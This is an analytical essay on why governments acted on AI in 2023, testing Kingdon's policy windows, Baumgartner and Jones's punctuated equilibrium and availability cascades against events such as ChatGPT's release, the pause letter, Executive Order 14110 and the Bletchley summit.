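# Policy windows, punctuated equilibrium and cascades: explaining government action on AI in 2023

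## What governments did about AI in 2023, and what needs explaining

In 2023 several governments turned their attention to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) after years of mostly leaving it to the companies that built it. The US Senate held prominent hearings, President Joe Biden signed a long executive order, and the British government convened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Three theories of how governments come to act offer explanations for this change: John Kingdon's multiple-streams account, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium, and Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's availability cascades. All three date from the twentieth century and grew out of work on other subjects, such as health policy, nuclear power and toxic waste.

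### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to collect feedback (OpenAI, 2022). It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to the HISTORY.com Editors (2025). In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated 22 March, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec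 institute he founded. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Hearings don't make law, but the chair, Richard Blumenthal, presented this one as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

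Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement proposed no policy. Within days the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was at the White House promoting a global summit on AI, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

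Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It told agencies to work on guidelines, tests and regulations, and it required some AI developers to report to the government. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, according to a statutory note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

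The Bletchley summit took place two days later, on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government (2023). The countries included the United States and China.

The European Union was already writing an AI law before 2023. Its officials began work on the AI Act in 2018 and published a draft in 2021 (National Journal, 2023), but early versions did not mention the general-purpose systems underlying tools like ChatGPT. In the EU, the events of 2023 therefore changed the contents of a law already in progress, whereas Britain and the United States had no such law to change. Congress had, however, passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in 2020, and Biden's order explicitly builds on two existing documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management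 Framework.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Much of the new activity concerned frontier models, a small class of general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "frontier" in nearly this sense, for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, but also includes some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. A model can drop out of the class simply because somebody trains a better one.

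Companies need a precise criterion to know whether a rule covers them. One such criterion is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is roughly one arithmetical step. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

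The order used computation as a stand-in for what worried officials. It targeted the "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly applicable model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is highly skilled at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer can count operations in advance but has to test a model to learn what it can do. The drafters therefore used the count as a provisional rule until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better.

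### Attention, agenda, instruments and legal force

"Why did governments act on AI in 2023?" runs together four questions that may well have different answers.

One thing to explain is why attention rose when it did. In November 2022, ChatGPT let anyone try a capable model for free. New capability is a poor explanation by itself, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and the models behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. New warnings are a poor explanation too, since the pause letter's references include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which were already years old. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but its press release does not name the pollster, and the Center had an incentive to pick a striking figure.

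The agenda is the short list of subjects that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Many subjects that fascinate the public never get onto it, but AI clearly did. By 25 July 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity.

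Senators gave different reasons for the change. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal emphasized Congress's failure to act in time on social media. These opening remarks are better evidence of how the senators wanted to explain themselves than of why they acted. Still, a theory based on public excitement accounts for only one of the two reasons.

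The choice of instrument also needs explaining. In May there was general agreement that AI needed regulating but much less on how, according to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Altman suggested licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Several senators from both parties liked the idea of a new federal agency, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Biden's order imposed a duty to report, with a compute threshold, and created no licence or new regulator. An explanation therefore has to cover where the idea for that reporting duty came from.

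Last comes legal force, on which the year's measures differed a good deal.

| Date in 2023 | Measure | New legal duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate subcommittee hearing | None |
| July | Commitments secured by the White House | None; companies made voluntary promises |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on training, security and test results for the largest models, and on large computing clusters |
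| 30 October | Code of conduct from the Group of Seven | None; voluntary |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | None |

The order was less of an exception than it looks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Its reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, an existing statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Congress, meanwhile, produced many proposals. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024. In late November 2023, specialists on a panel still could not tell what legislators would do (*One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2023).

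Governments that gave stronger warnings about AI did not always take stronger legal action. Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely, but said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The White House talked more about bias, jobs and national security, yet it imposed a reporting duty. If alarm alone explained government action, Britain would have imposed the stronger rules. Other possible explanations include Biden's access to a suitable statute and Sunak's wish for AI companies to invest in Britain.

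### What the pause letter got and did not get

The pause letter is a good example of how a theory can succeed on one of these questions and fail on another. Suppose that spreading alarm was what drove events. As an account of attention this does fairly well. The letter drew thousands of signatures, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's leading negotiators on AI, said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after it appeared. (Tudorache was defending the EU's approach against Britain's at the time, and had a motive for making London look late.)

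Alarm does not explain governments' choice of instruments well. If alarm had determined the content of policy, the pause demanded in the letter's title should have had the best chance of being adopted, but no government imposed one. Under Biden's order, a company could still train a model far larger than GPT-4, provided that it reported what it was doing.

Some of the letter's lesser requests fared better. The signatories also asked for tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, ways of marking AI-generated content, and a system of audits. Biden's order included similar measures on tracking and marking, and it told agencies to work on guidance for auditing. Officials may have taken these ideas from the letter. It is equally possible that specialists had been discussing the proposals for some time and the drafters of both documents picked them up. The documents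 are seven months apart, which is long enough for either explanation, and only the earlier history of the proposals can settle the question.

### Three theories, sometimes rivals

Kingdon held that policy changes when advocates join a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics. He called the opportunity to do this a policy window. Because the window is brief, people who prepared their proposals beforehand have a large advantage.

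Baumgartner and Jones argued that policy barely changes for long periods and then moves in large jumps. According to Casey's (2023) summary, this happens because people, and therefore institutions, cannot respond to every signal as it arrives, so policy falls behind events and then catches up suddenly.

Kuran and Sunstein described a cascade in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which gets more people talking about it. Campaigners can start or steer such a cascade, and officials who feel the pressure may respond more strongly to a danger than the evidence warrants.

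Punctuated equilibrium and cascades offer rival explanations for the rise in attention. If Baumgartner and Jones have the better account of 2023, officials were catching up with evidence about large models that had been building up for years. If Kuran and Sunstein do, attention drew more attention, and talk of extinction should have grown much faster than any evidence about it. Each theory may be right about a different risk. In early 2023, anyone could see chatbots inventing facts, while loss of human control was still a forecast.

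The theories disagree much less about the choice of instrument, because only Kingdon has a developed account of why one proposal wins over another. Their explanations can also be combined without contradiction. A cascade might have opened the policy window, years of institutional delay might explain why so much came through it at once, and proposals already written might explain what Biden signed. On legal force, Kingdon's favourable politics and Baumgartner and Jones's slow institutions may be nearly the same explanation, since a president can sign an order alone but a bill has to pass both chambers of Congress.

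When the three theories are combined this freely, they fit almost any sequence of events. They could have explained events just as smoothly if Biden had required licenses for frontier models or if the summit had collapsed. Each theory is most useful on the question where it could turn out to be wrong.

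## How policy windows work: Kingdon's multiple-streams account

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple-streams account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He asked why officials in Washington took some subjects seriously while neglecting others, and why they considered only a few of the possible responses. He drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, researchers and others who worked on federal health and transportation policy. Because he went back each year, he could follow subjects as they gained and lost attention, without relying entirely on people's later memories.

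The media came up as important in only about a quarter of Kingdon's interviews, whereas academics, researchers and consultants came up in about two thirds, a result that bears directly on 2023. His interviewees were policy specialists, who may well overrate the importance of other specialists, and two fields of American government in the late 1970s are a narrow base for a general theory. Other scholars have since applied the theory much more widely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that used it, covering 66 countries.

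### From the garbage can to three streams

Kingdon started from the "garbage can model", which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972 to describe organisations whose members have unclear aims, little time and a patchy grasp of how the organisation works. In this model, a decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have with them, and the outcome depends largely on what is in the bin at the time. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon notes that people often promote solutions to keep a job or expand their unit, without having a particular problem in mind.

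He applied this to the federal government and sorted its activity into three streams, each with its own participants and its own pace.

The problem stream contains conditions that somebody wants officials to treat as problems. People put up with many bad conditions for years, and a condition becomes a problem only when they come to think government should act on it. Officials may notice a condition because an indicator such as the crime rate changes, a crisis or accident occurs (a "focusing event"), or an existing programme is going badly. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) explains that somebody usually still has to persuade officials to see the condition as a problem, and calls such people problem brokers.

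In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The political stream consists of governments, legislatures, parties, interest groups and the national mood, meaning what officials believe the public thinks. Officials may act on that belief even when it is wrong.

Kingdon also distinguished visible participants, such as presidents and prominent legislators, from specialists whom the public rarely hears about. Visible participants mostly affect which subjects reach the agenda, while specialists mostly affect which responses officials consider. So the senators who drew attention to AI in 2023 may not be the reason Biden's order contained a reporting duty.

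The theory relies heavily on ambiguity, which Herweg and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. Someone who knew everything about a chatbot could still see it as a consumer product, a threat to jobs or a matter of national security. An advocate can therefore choose the description that suits their proposal, and busy officials who have not yet decided what they want may accept that description.

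### Softening up and the survival of proposals

Kingdon compared the specialists' world to the "primeval soup" in which molecules collided and combined, and some of the combinations lasted. Specialists try out ideas on each other over lunch, circulate papers, testify and draft bills. When a proposal meets resistance, they amend it and try again. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and it often takes years. It improves the proposal and gets the audience used to it, so that an idea that sounded eccentric at first eventually sounds like one a sensible official could approve.

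A proposal is more likely to survive if specialists think it can work in practice, it fits their values, its cost is tolerable, and politicians seem likely to accept it. It can meet all four conditions before anyone knows which problem it will be attached to.

This part of the theory explains the most about the content of policy. Officials under pressure usually choose from proposals that specialists have already prepared, rather than surveying every possible response and picking the best. A drastic demand that emerges with the crisis is therefore at a disadvantage against a modest measure that has been around for five years.

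### How windows open and close

Problems and politics can each open a policy window. When a crisis or a worsening indicator opens one, advocates have to show officials that their proposal would deal with the problem. When an election or a shift in the national mood opens one, a new government may be looking for proposals that suit its programme, so advocates can offer theirs first and find a problem for it afterwards.

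Some windows open on a schedule, as with budgets, elections and laws that need renewal, while others open without warning. Kingdon also found that a success in one field can open a window in a neighbouring one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, advocates of trucking deregulation could cite that as a precedent, and they got their own law in 1980.

Kingdon calls joining the three streams while a window is open "coupling", and policy entrepreneurs do most of it. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes him as saying that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon also likened them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that skilled entrepreneurs can make better use of a window than unskilled ones but cannot open it themselves.

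Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), because attention moves to another problem before officials have time to consider options from scratch. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists other reasons from Kingdon. The crisis may pass or a key official may leave. People may decide that the effort is unlikely to succeed, or fail to agree on a single proposal. A window can also close because the problem appears to have been fixed, even if it hasn't been. A weak measure may therefore end the chance of passing a strong one, which raises the question of whether the voluntary commitments of July 2023 made binding rules more or less likely.

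### A case from Kingdon: health maintenance organisations

One of Kingdon's cases is the health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provides medical care to its members for a fixed regular payment. American doctors usually charged for each service and so earned more by doing more. An HMO keeps whatever it does not spend on treatment, so it has a reason to keep members healthy and avoid unnecessary procedures.

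The problem was that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes Congress had created in 1965 for older and poorer Americans, were costing far more than expected by the end of the decade. Officials in the Nixon administration could see this in their own budgets, so they learned of the problem through both an indicator and feedback from existing programmes.

The solution, prepaid medical plans, was much older than the problem, and nobody had designed these plans to control the costs of Medicare. Doctors had been running them since at least the 1930s, some for workers on remote construction sites, and the Kaiser plan in California had grown large.

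In politics, Democrats were pressing for national health insurance. The administration wanted a health policy of its own that would not require a large new federal programme.

Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minnesota, coupled the streams. Early in 1970 he met senior officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and argued that government could restrain costs by encouraging prepaid plans to compete with ordinary doctors. He named the plans "health maintenance organisations", which made an old arrangement sound new and put the emphasis on health. Nixon endorsed the idea in a message to Congress in February 1971. A department white paper that year set a goal of 1,700 HMOs by 1980, according to *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975).

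Congress did not pass the HMO Act until the end of 1973. By then legislators had added requirements on benefits and enrolment that made it harder for HMOs to compete on price, and the country had far fewer than 1,700 HMOs by 1980. Kingdon's theory explains well why the White House became interested when it did and why it chose prepaid plans over another remedy. It explains less well the three years in Congress, when other people changed Ellwood's proposal.

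### One window for the agenda, another for the decision

Kingdon mainly explained how subjects and proposals come under serious consideration, which is separate from how they are adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) still treats it as an open question why some policies reach the agenda but are never adopted. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) added a second round of coupling to account for adoption. If the first round succeeds, a worked-out proposal goes before the people who can adopt it, and this opens a decision window.

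Although a policy entrepreneur can be anyone in or out of government, building a majority in the second round takes a political entrepreneur, someone in an elected leadership position such as a minister or an influential legislator. Political entrepreneurs may offer concessions, combine several measures in one package, or present the proposal differently to different groups. The proposal can change a good deal in the process, as the HMO bill did.

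The distinction matters for 2023 because a hearing is evidence only about the agenda. AI had clearly reached the agenda when the Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman in May. The lack of a subsequent law doesn't contradict the theory, but it raises questions that the original version left vague: which senator tried to assemble a majority, for which bill, and what could that senator offer opponents? The decision window probably never opened if no senator tried, but it opened and closed if one tried and failed.

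A president can sign an executive order, and a prime minister can call a summit, without a legislative majority, so successful coupling in the first round can lead almost directly to action. Legislation does need a majority, but Rishi Sunak's party had one in the House of Commons in 2023, and a government in that position can usually pass its bills. A shortage of votes therefore explains the lack of a British AI law much less well than the lack of an American one. Sunak's stated wish not to rush to regulate, or the lack of a bill that ministers thought was ready, may be better explanations.

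### Does the theory fit any outcome?

A researcher who knows that a policy passed can always go back and find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics. If the policy failed, the researcher can conclude that one of the three was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves warned that the theory can serve as a "deus ex machina", a plot device that conveniently resolves the story. *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter, cites critics who think that models of this kind label events without explaining them. The chapter itself concludes, more mildly, that the garbage can model is better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why.

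Researchers have made the problem worse by using the framework's terms loosely. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *From policy theory to application* that a review of studies of the European Union found a different definition of the political stream in every one. When definitions are this flexible, almost any case will fit the framework.

These scholars respond by stating in advance what a researcher must find. Their core hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Each of these conditions has its own requirements.

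| Part of the theory | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Problem stream | An indicator, event or programme result drew officials' attention, and a problem broker persuaded them that it was a problem |
| Policy stream | At least one available proposal met the survival criteria |
| Political stream | A key policymaker, such as a minister or influential legislator, backed the proposal and was willing to build a majority for it |
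| Policy window | Officials came to see the problem as pressing, or the government, legislature or national mood changed |
| Policy entrepreneur | Someone invested time, energy, reputation or money in moving the issue up the agenda |

Some parts of Kingdon's account are quite easy to measure. Herweg and colleagues describe a study that identified Lisa Jackson, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as a policy entrepreneur on climate change by comparing how many speeches she and her predecessors gave on it. They also recommend studying windows that opened but led to no policy change, because researchers who look only at successes cannot tell whether the supposed causes made any difference.

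These rules make the theory testable, but it is still not easy to refute, because a claim that something is "more likely" has to be tested on many cases, and 2023 supplies only a few. The rules can also be too strict. To show that a problem opened a window, Herweg and colleagues want evidence that politicians thought it threatened their re-election. AI posed little electoral threat to Biden or Sunak in 2023, so a researcher who followed this rule strictly might conclude that no such window opened. It seems more reasonable to treat electoral danger as one reason why politicians find a problem pressing, but each relaxation of this kind makes the test less rigorous.

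Cairney, in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, expects the more rigorous rules to appeal to a small core of specialists but not to most users of the theory. People can still say that ChatGPT "opened a policy window" without checking any row of the table.

### Are the streams really separate?

According to DeLeo and colleagues, the assumption that gets the most scholarly attention is that the streams are independent, so that what happens in one does not affect the others. The assumption matters because a group that could produce the problem, the proposal and the political support together would not need to wait for a window.

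Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, distinguish the streams by the kind of actor in each. Networks of experts define problems, groups attached to a particular policy tool promote solutions, and coalitions fight over the political decision. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the largest technology companies do not fit this division because they exert influence within and across all three streams. They add a technology stream to describe the companies' control over the technology itself. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in Big Tech.

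They cite as evidence the companies' wealth, ownership of digital infrastructure, lobbying spending and growing involvement in research. This shows that the companies had the means to influence policy, but it is weaker evidence that they determined any particular decision. To show that, a researcher would have to follow one measure through its drafts and find a company getting its way against somebody who wanted something else.

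In the sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh go further and describe Big Tech companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which are active in every stream, at every stage of policy from agenda to implementation, and across many fields of policy at once. They use the term as an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real companies, and accept that institutions and politics limit what the companies achieve. Taeihagh told NUS, his university in Singapore, that the team had expected more clashes between the companies and governments, but found the two sides moving towards "symbiosis" as governments took up the companies' tools. He added that public backlash can still stop the companies.

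Defenders of the theory answer that independence is a conceptual device, and Herweg and colleagues write that streams only need to flow "as if" they were independent. This reply is not very satisfying. If a company's lobbyists wrote a proposal because its engineers were about to release a product that would alarm people, treating the two events as unconnected would hide the most interesting fact in the case. It would be better to check independence in each case by finding out when a proposal first appeared, who paid for the work on it and what problem it was meant to solve.

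OpenAI is an obvious candidate for such a check. It released the product that drew attention to AI, its chief executive suggested a licensing scheme to the Senate, and two weeks later his name appeared on the statement on extinction risk. That put one company in all three streams within six months. Yet no government adopted his licensing scheme in 2023, so being everywhere was not enough to get it through. (A company may also be perfectly content with a lighter rule than the one its chief executive suggests in public.)

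### What the theory predicts for 2023

Neither the United States nor Britain had a new head of government in 2023. Biden had been in office since 2021 and Sunak since October 2022. Republicans had taken over the House of Representatives in January, but they had not campaigned on AI. If a window opened, a problem or a change in the national mood must have opened it, and ChatGPT is the natural candidate. It is an unusual focusing event because it involved no accident or disaster, but personal experience also counts, and millions of people, including legislators, could try the chatbot themselves.

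Given such a window, Kingdon's theory predicts that the measures governments adopted existed in recognisable form before November 2022. Specialists should have been circulating and revising them for some years, and the versions that won should look more practical and less costly than those that lost. The failure of the pause demanded in the Future of Life Institute's letter fits this prediction but supports it only weakly, because most proposals fail under any theory. A stronger test is whether the reporting duty and the compute threshold can be traced to earlier discussions among specialists.

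Kingdon wrote that "one can nearly always pinpoint a particular person", or at most a few, who moved a subject up the agenda. For each measure, it should therefore also be possible to find somebody who had invested in the proposal beforehand and then presented it to officials as the answer to a problem the officials had just noticed. A similar proposal from a think tank would not be enough, because in a field with hundreds of papers somebody has always published one. The evidence has to connect the earlier proposal to the people who wrote the later rule.

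Kingdon's account implies that proposals ready early in the year would do better than those still in preparation when attention moved on. Measures that a president or prime minister could take alone would come first, and bills would stall unless a legislator was visibly putting together a majority.

Several findings would count against this account. One would be that officials surveyed the options from scratch and designed their response to fit the problem. Another would be that the people who had prepared proposals for years had no contact with the drafters, or lost to newcomers with nothing prepared. A third would be that an earlier opening, such as the release of GPT-3 in 2020, offered the same problem, proposals and political support but produced no action. The strongest evidence against the account would be a binding rule that nobody had suggested before ChatGPT and that officials wrote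 within a few months because the public was frightened.

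## How long stability gives way to sudden change: punctuated equilibrium

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to know why the same government, under the same rules, leaves most policies nearly alone for decades and then overturns one within a few years. They borrowed the name of their theory from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts.

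*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010), first published in 1993, is Baumgartner and Jones's main statement of punctuated equilibrium. Their proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), listed eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. They followed these issues across the twentieth century using press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data. Because this evidence spans decades, unlike Kingdon's four years of interviews, it can show an arrangement that looks permanent being built and then collapsing.

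### Policy monopolies and the images that support them

Presidents and legislatures can consider only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, which political scientists call subsystems. A typical subsystem consists of officials in one agency, members of one or two committees, and the interest groups that regularly deal with them. Hundreds of subsystems can work in parallel, mostly out of public view, and they usually change policy in small steps.

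Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that a monopoly has a definable institutional structure responsible for the policy and a powerful idea that supports it. The idea forms part of the policy image, which is how people commonly understand an issue, including both facts and emotional tone. If most people associate an industry with progress and technical skill, they see little reason to interfere with the experts who run it.

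Policy monopolies last because of negative feedback, in which a push in one direction is met by a push back, as when a thermostat turns up the heating in a cooling room. In positive feedback, each change makes the next more likely. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones give the example of politicians who talk about the cost of prescription drugs because voters are worried, and whose talk then worries voters more.

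People who keep losing inside a subsystem have a reason to take their case to another venue, an institution that also has authority to decide the issue. This can backfire. Baumgartner and colleagues mention immigrant rights groups in Europe that won in national courts, after which their opponents appealed to the European Union and blunted those victories.

### Nuclear power: image and venue change together

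In 1955 many Americans believed that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", create jobs, make the air cleaner and reduce dependence on imported oil. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and had the main responsibility for protecting the public from its hazards, according to Walker (1997). In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive control over nuclear bills. Opponents therefore had to persuade one agency and one committee, both of which wanted the industry to grow.

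*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarises what happened next. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety. The scientists' doubts were especially damaging because the monopoly relied on deference to experts, who now disagreed in public. Critics used the public hearings on reactor licences to make their case, and during the 1970s negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up the subject. Courts applied a 1969 environmental law to licences the Commission had already granted, while state and local governments used planning rules to delay new plants.

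The new image and the new venues reinforced each other. An environmental committee has a much stronger claim to a debate about radiation than to one about cheap electricity. Its hearings give critics a platform and reporters a story, so the image of danger spreads and other institutions find their own reasons to step in.

The Commission closed in 1975 and the Joint Committee in 1977, before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant impressed the danger of nuclear power on the public. The accident, a focusing event of the kind Kingdon described, therefore cannot have broken this monopoly, although it probably made the old arrangement impossible to restore.

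The case explains the change in regulation better than why companies stopped ordering reactors. Construction costs rose in the 1970s and demand for electricity grew more slowly than the industry had expected, so orders would probably have fallen anyway. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), which applied the theory to Britain's nuclear industry, found some support for it but concluded that it dealt poorly with external events and international influences. Both weaknesses matter for 2023, when a company's product launch started the rush of attention and one of the main results was an international summit.

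### Limited attention and friction

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, extended the theory to government as a whole, including subjects that no monopoly controls. They argued that officials rarely lack information, because interest groups, agencies and academics send them far more than they can use. The difficulty is deciding what to take seriously. Officials often rely on one or two indicators and neglect the others until something forces them to notice a neglected one, which they then give too much weight.

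Jones and Baumgartner's example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Red Cross had reported on abuses in 2003, and soldiers and relatives of the guards had also raised concerns. Policymakers in Washington paid little attention until an American television network broadcast photographs in 2004. Congress then discussed almost nothing else for days, although much of the information had already been reported.

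Institutions add friction, meaning costs and rules that keep them from responding to pressure until it passes a threshold. Congress reformed Social Security, the federal pension system, in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes in the next decade, even though two presidents asked for more and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. An observer in 1948 might reasonably have called this gridlock, which ended in 1950 when Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and brought many more workers into the system.

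### A threshold response in numbers

Suppose S is the strength of the signal reaching a government and R is the size of its response. A government without friction would respond in proportion, so that R = S. If friction reduced the response by a fixed amount of 2, the government would do nothing until the signal passed 2, and after that R = S − 2.

Jones and Baumgartner think a fixed cost is unrealistic. Opponents can use the rules to block action while pressure is weak, but when pressure is strong, politicians may join the winning side and push for more than the signal justifies. To represent this, they cube the signal. The formula R = S³/16 is a version that gives convenient numbers.

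| Signal (S) | Response in proportion | Response with a fixed cost of 2 | Response with the signal cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 13.5 |

If the government's response is proportional to the cube of the signal, it does too little when the signal is below 4 and too much when the signal is above 4. When the signal rises by half, from 4 to 6, the response more than triples. A fixed cost can explain delay but not overreaction.

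The cube is only an illustration, and Jones and Baumgartner say the particular formula is arbitrary. They also think the threshold moves, so a signal that would get action in a quiet year may fail when officials are busy with a war or a recession.

A government that responds suddenly and on a large scale may be catching up rather than overreacting. If a problem grows by one unit a year and a government ignores it for four years, then does five units of work in the fifth, it has acted abruptly but done the right amount in total. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure the problem as well as the response. That is hard for AI in 2023 because experts disagreed about how dangerous the models were.

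### A high peak and fat tails

Jones and Baumgartner argue that if officials responded in proportion to many independent signals, yearly policy changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should instead produce a high peak of tiny changes, few moderate changes, and "fat tails", meaning more very large changes than a bell curve would have.

Baumgartner and colleagues found this shape in the yearly changes to 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. According to Cairney, a normal distribution would produce about 15 to 20 outliers among roughly 3,300 changes, but 75 of the actual changes were increases of more than 160 percent. Other researchers found the same general pattern in countries including Britain, France, Germany and Denmark.

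Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. The fourth central moment is the average of the deviations from the mean, each raised to the fourth power, so extreme values count heavily. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

If ten yearly changes in a policy are −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 20, their mean is 2 and their deviations from it are −4, −3, −2 (five times), −1, 0 and 18. The squared deviations add up to 370, so the variance is 37. The fourth powers add up to 105,394, so the fourth central moment is 10,539.4. Dividing this by 37² (1,369) gives a kurtosis of about 7.7, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Without the 20, the kurtosis is about 3.1, so a single year accounts for nearly all of the difference.

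Jones and Baumgartner ran a much larger version on a computer. They generated 10,000 normally distributed signals and cubed them once to represent the limits of human attention, which gave a kurtosis of about 36. Cubing the results again to represent institutional rules raised the kurtosis to about 977. The simulation shows that friction can produce fat tails, but not that it produced the ones in the federal budget.

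Better evidence comes from comparing stages of policymaking. Holding a hearing is easier than passing a law, so if friction causes sudden change, laws should change more abruptly than hearings. Baumgartner and colleagues report that changes in congressional hearings, newspaper coverage and bill introductions are closer to normally distributed than changes in laws and budgets.

Fat tails can have causes other than friction. Suppose that programmes fall into two equal groups, and that yearly changes in each group follow a perfect bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 5 in the other. The combined changes have a kurtosis of about 5.6 without any friction. Jones and Baumgartner also list cascades, in which people copy each other's reactions, as a source of fat tails. A high kurtosis therefore cannot show whether friction or a cascade caused the fat tails, and explaining 2023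 requires telling the two apart.

### Why one jump proves little

The burst of activity on AI in 2023 does not by itself confirm punctuated equilibrium, because kurtosis describes a set of changes and the burst is only one. Even ten changes are too few for much confidence. If the last number in the example had been 200 instead of 20, the kurtosis would have risen only to about 8.1, the maximum for ten numbers.

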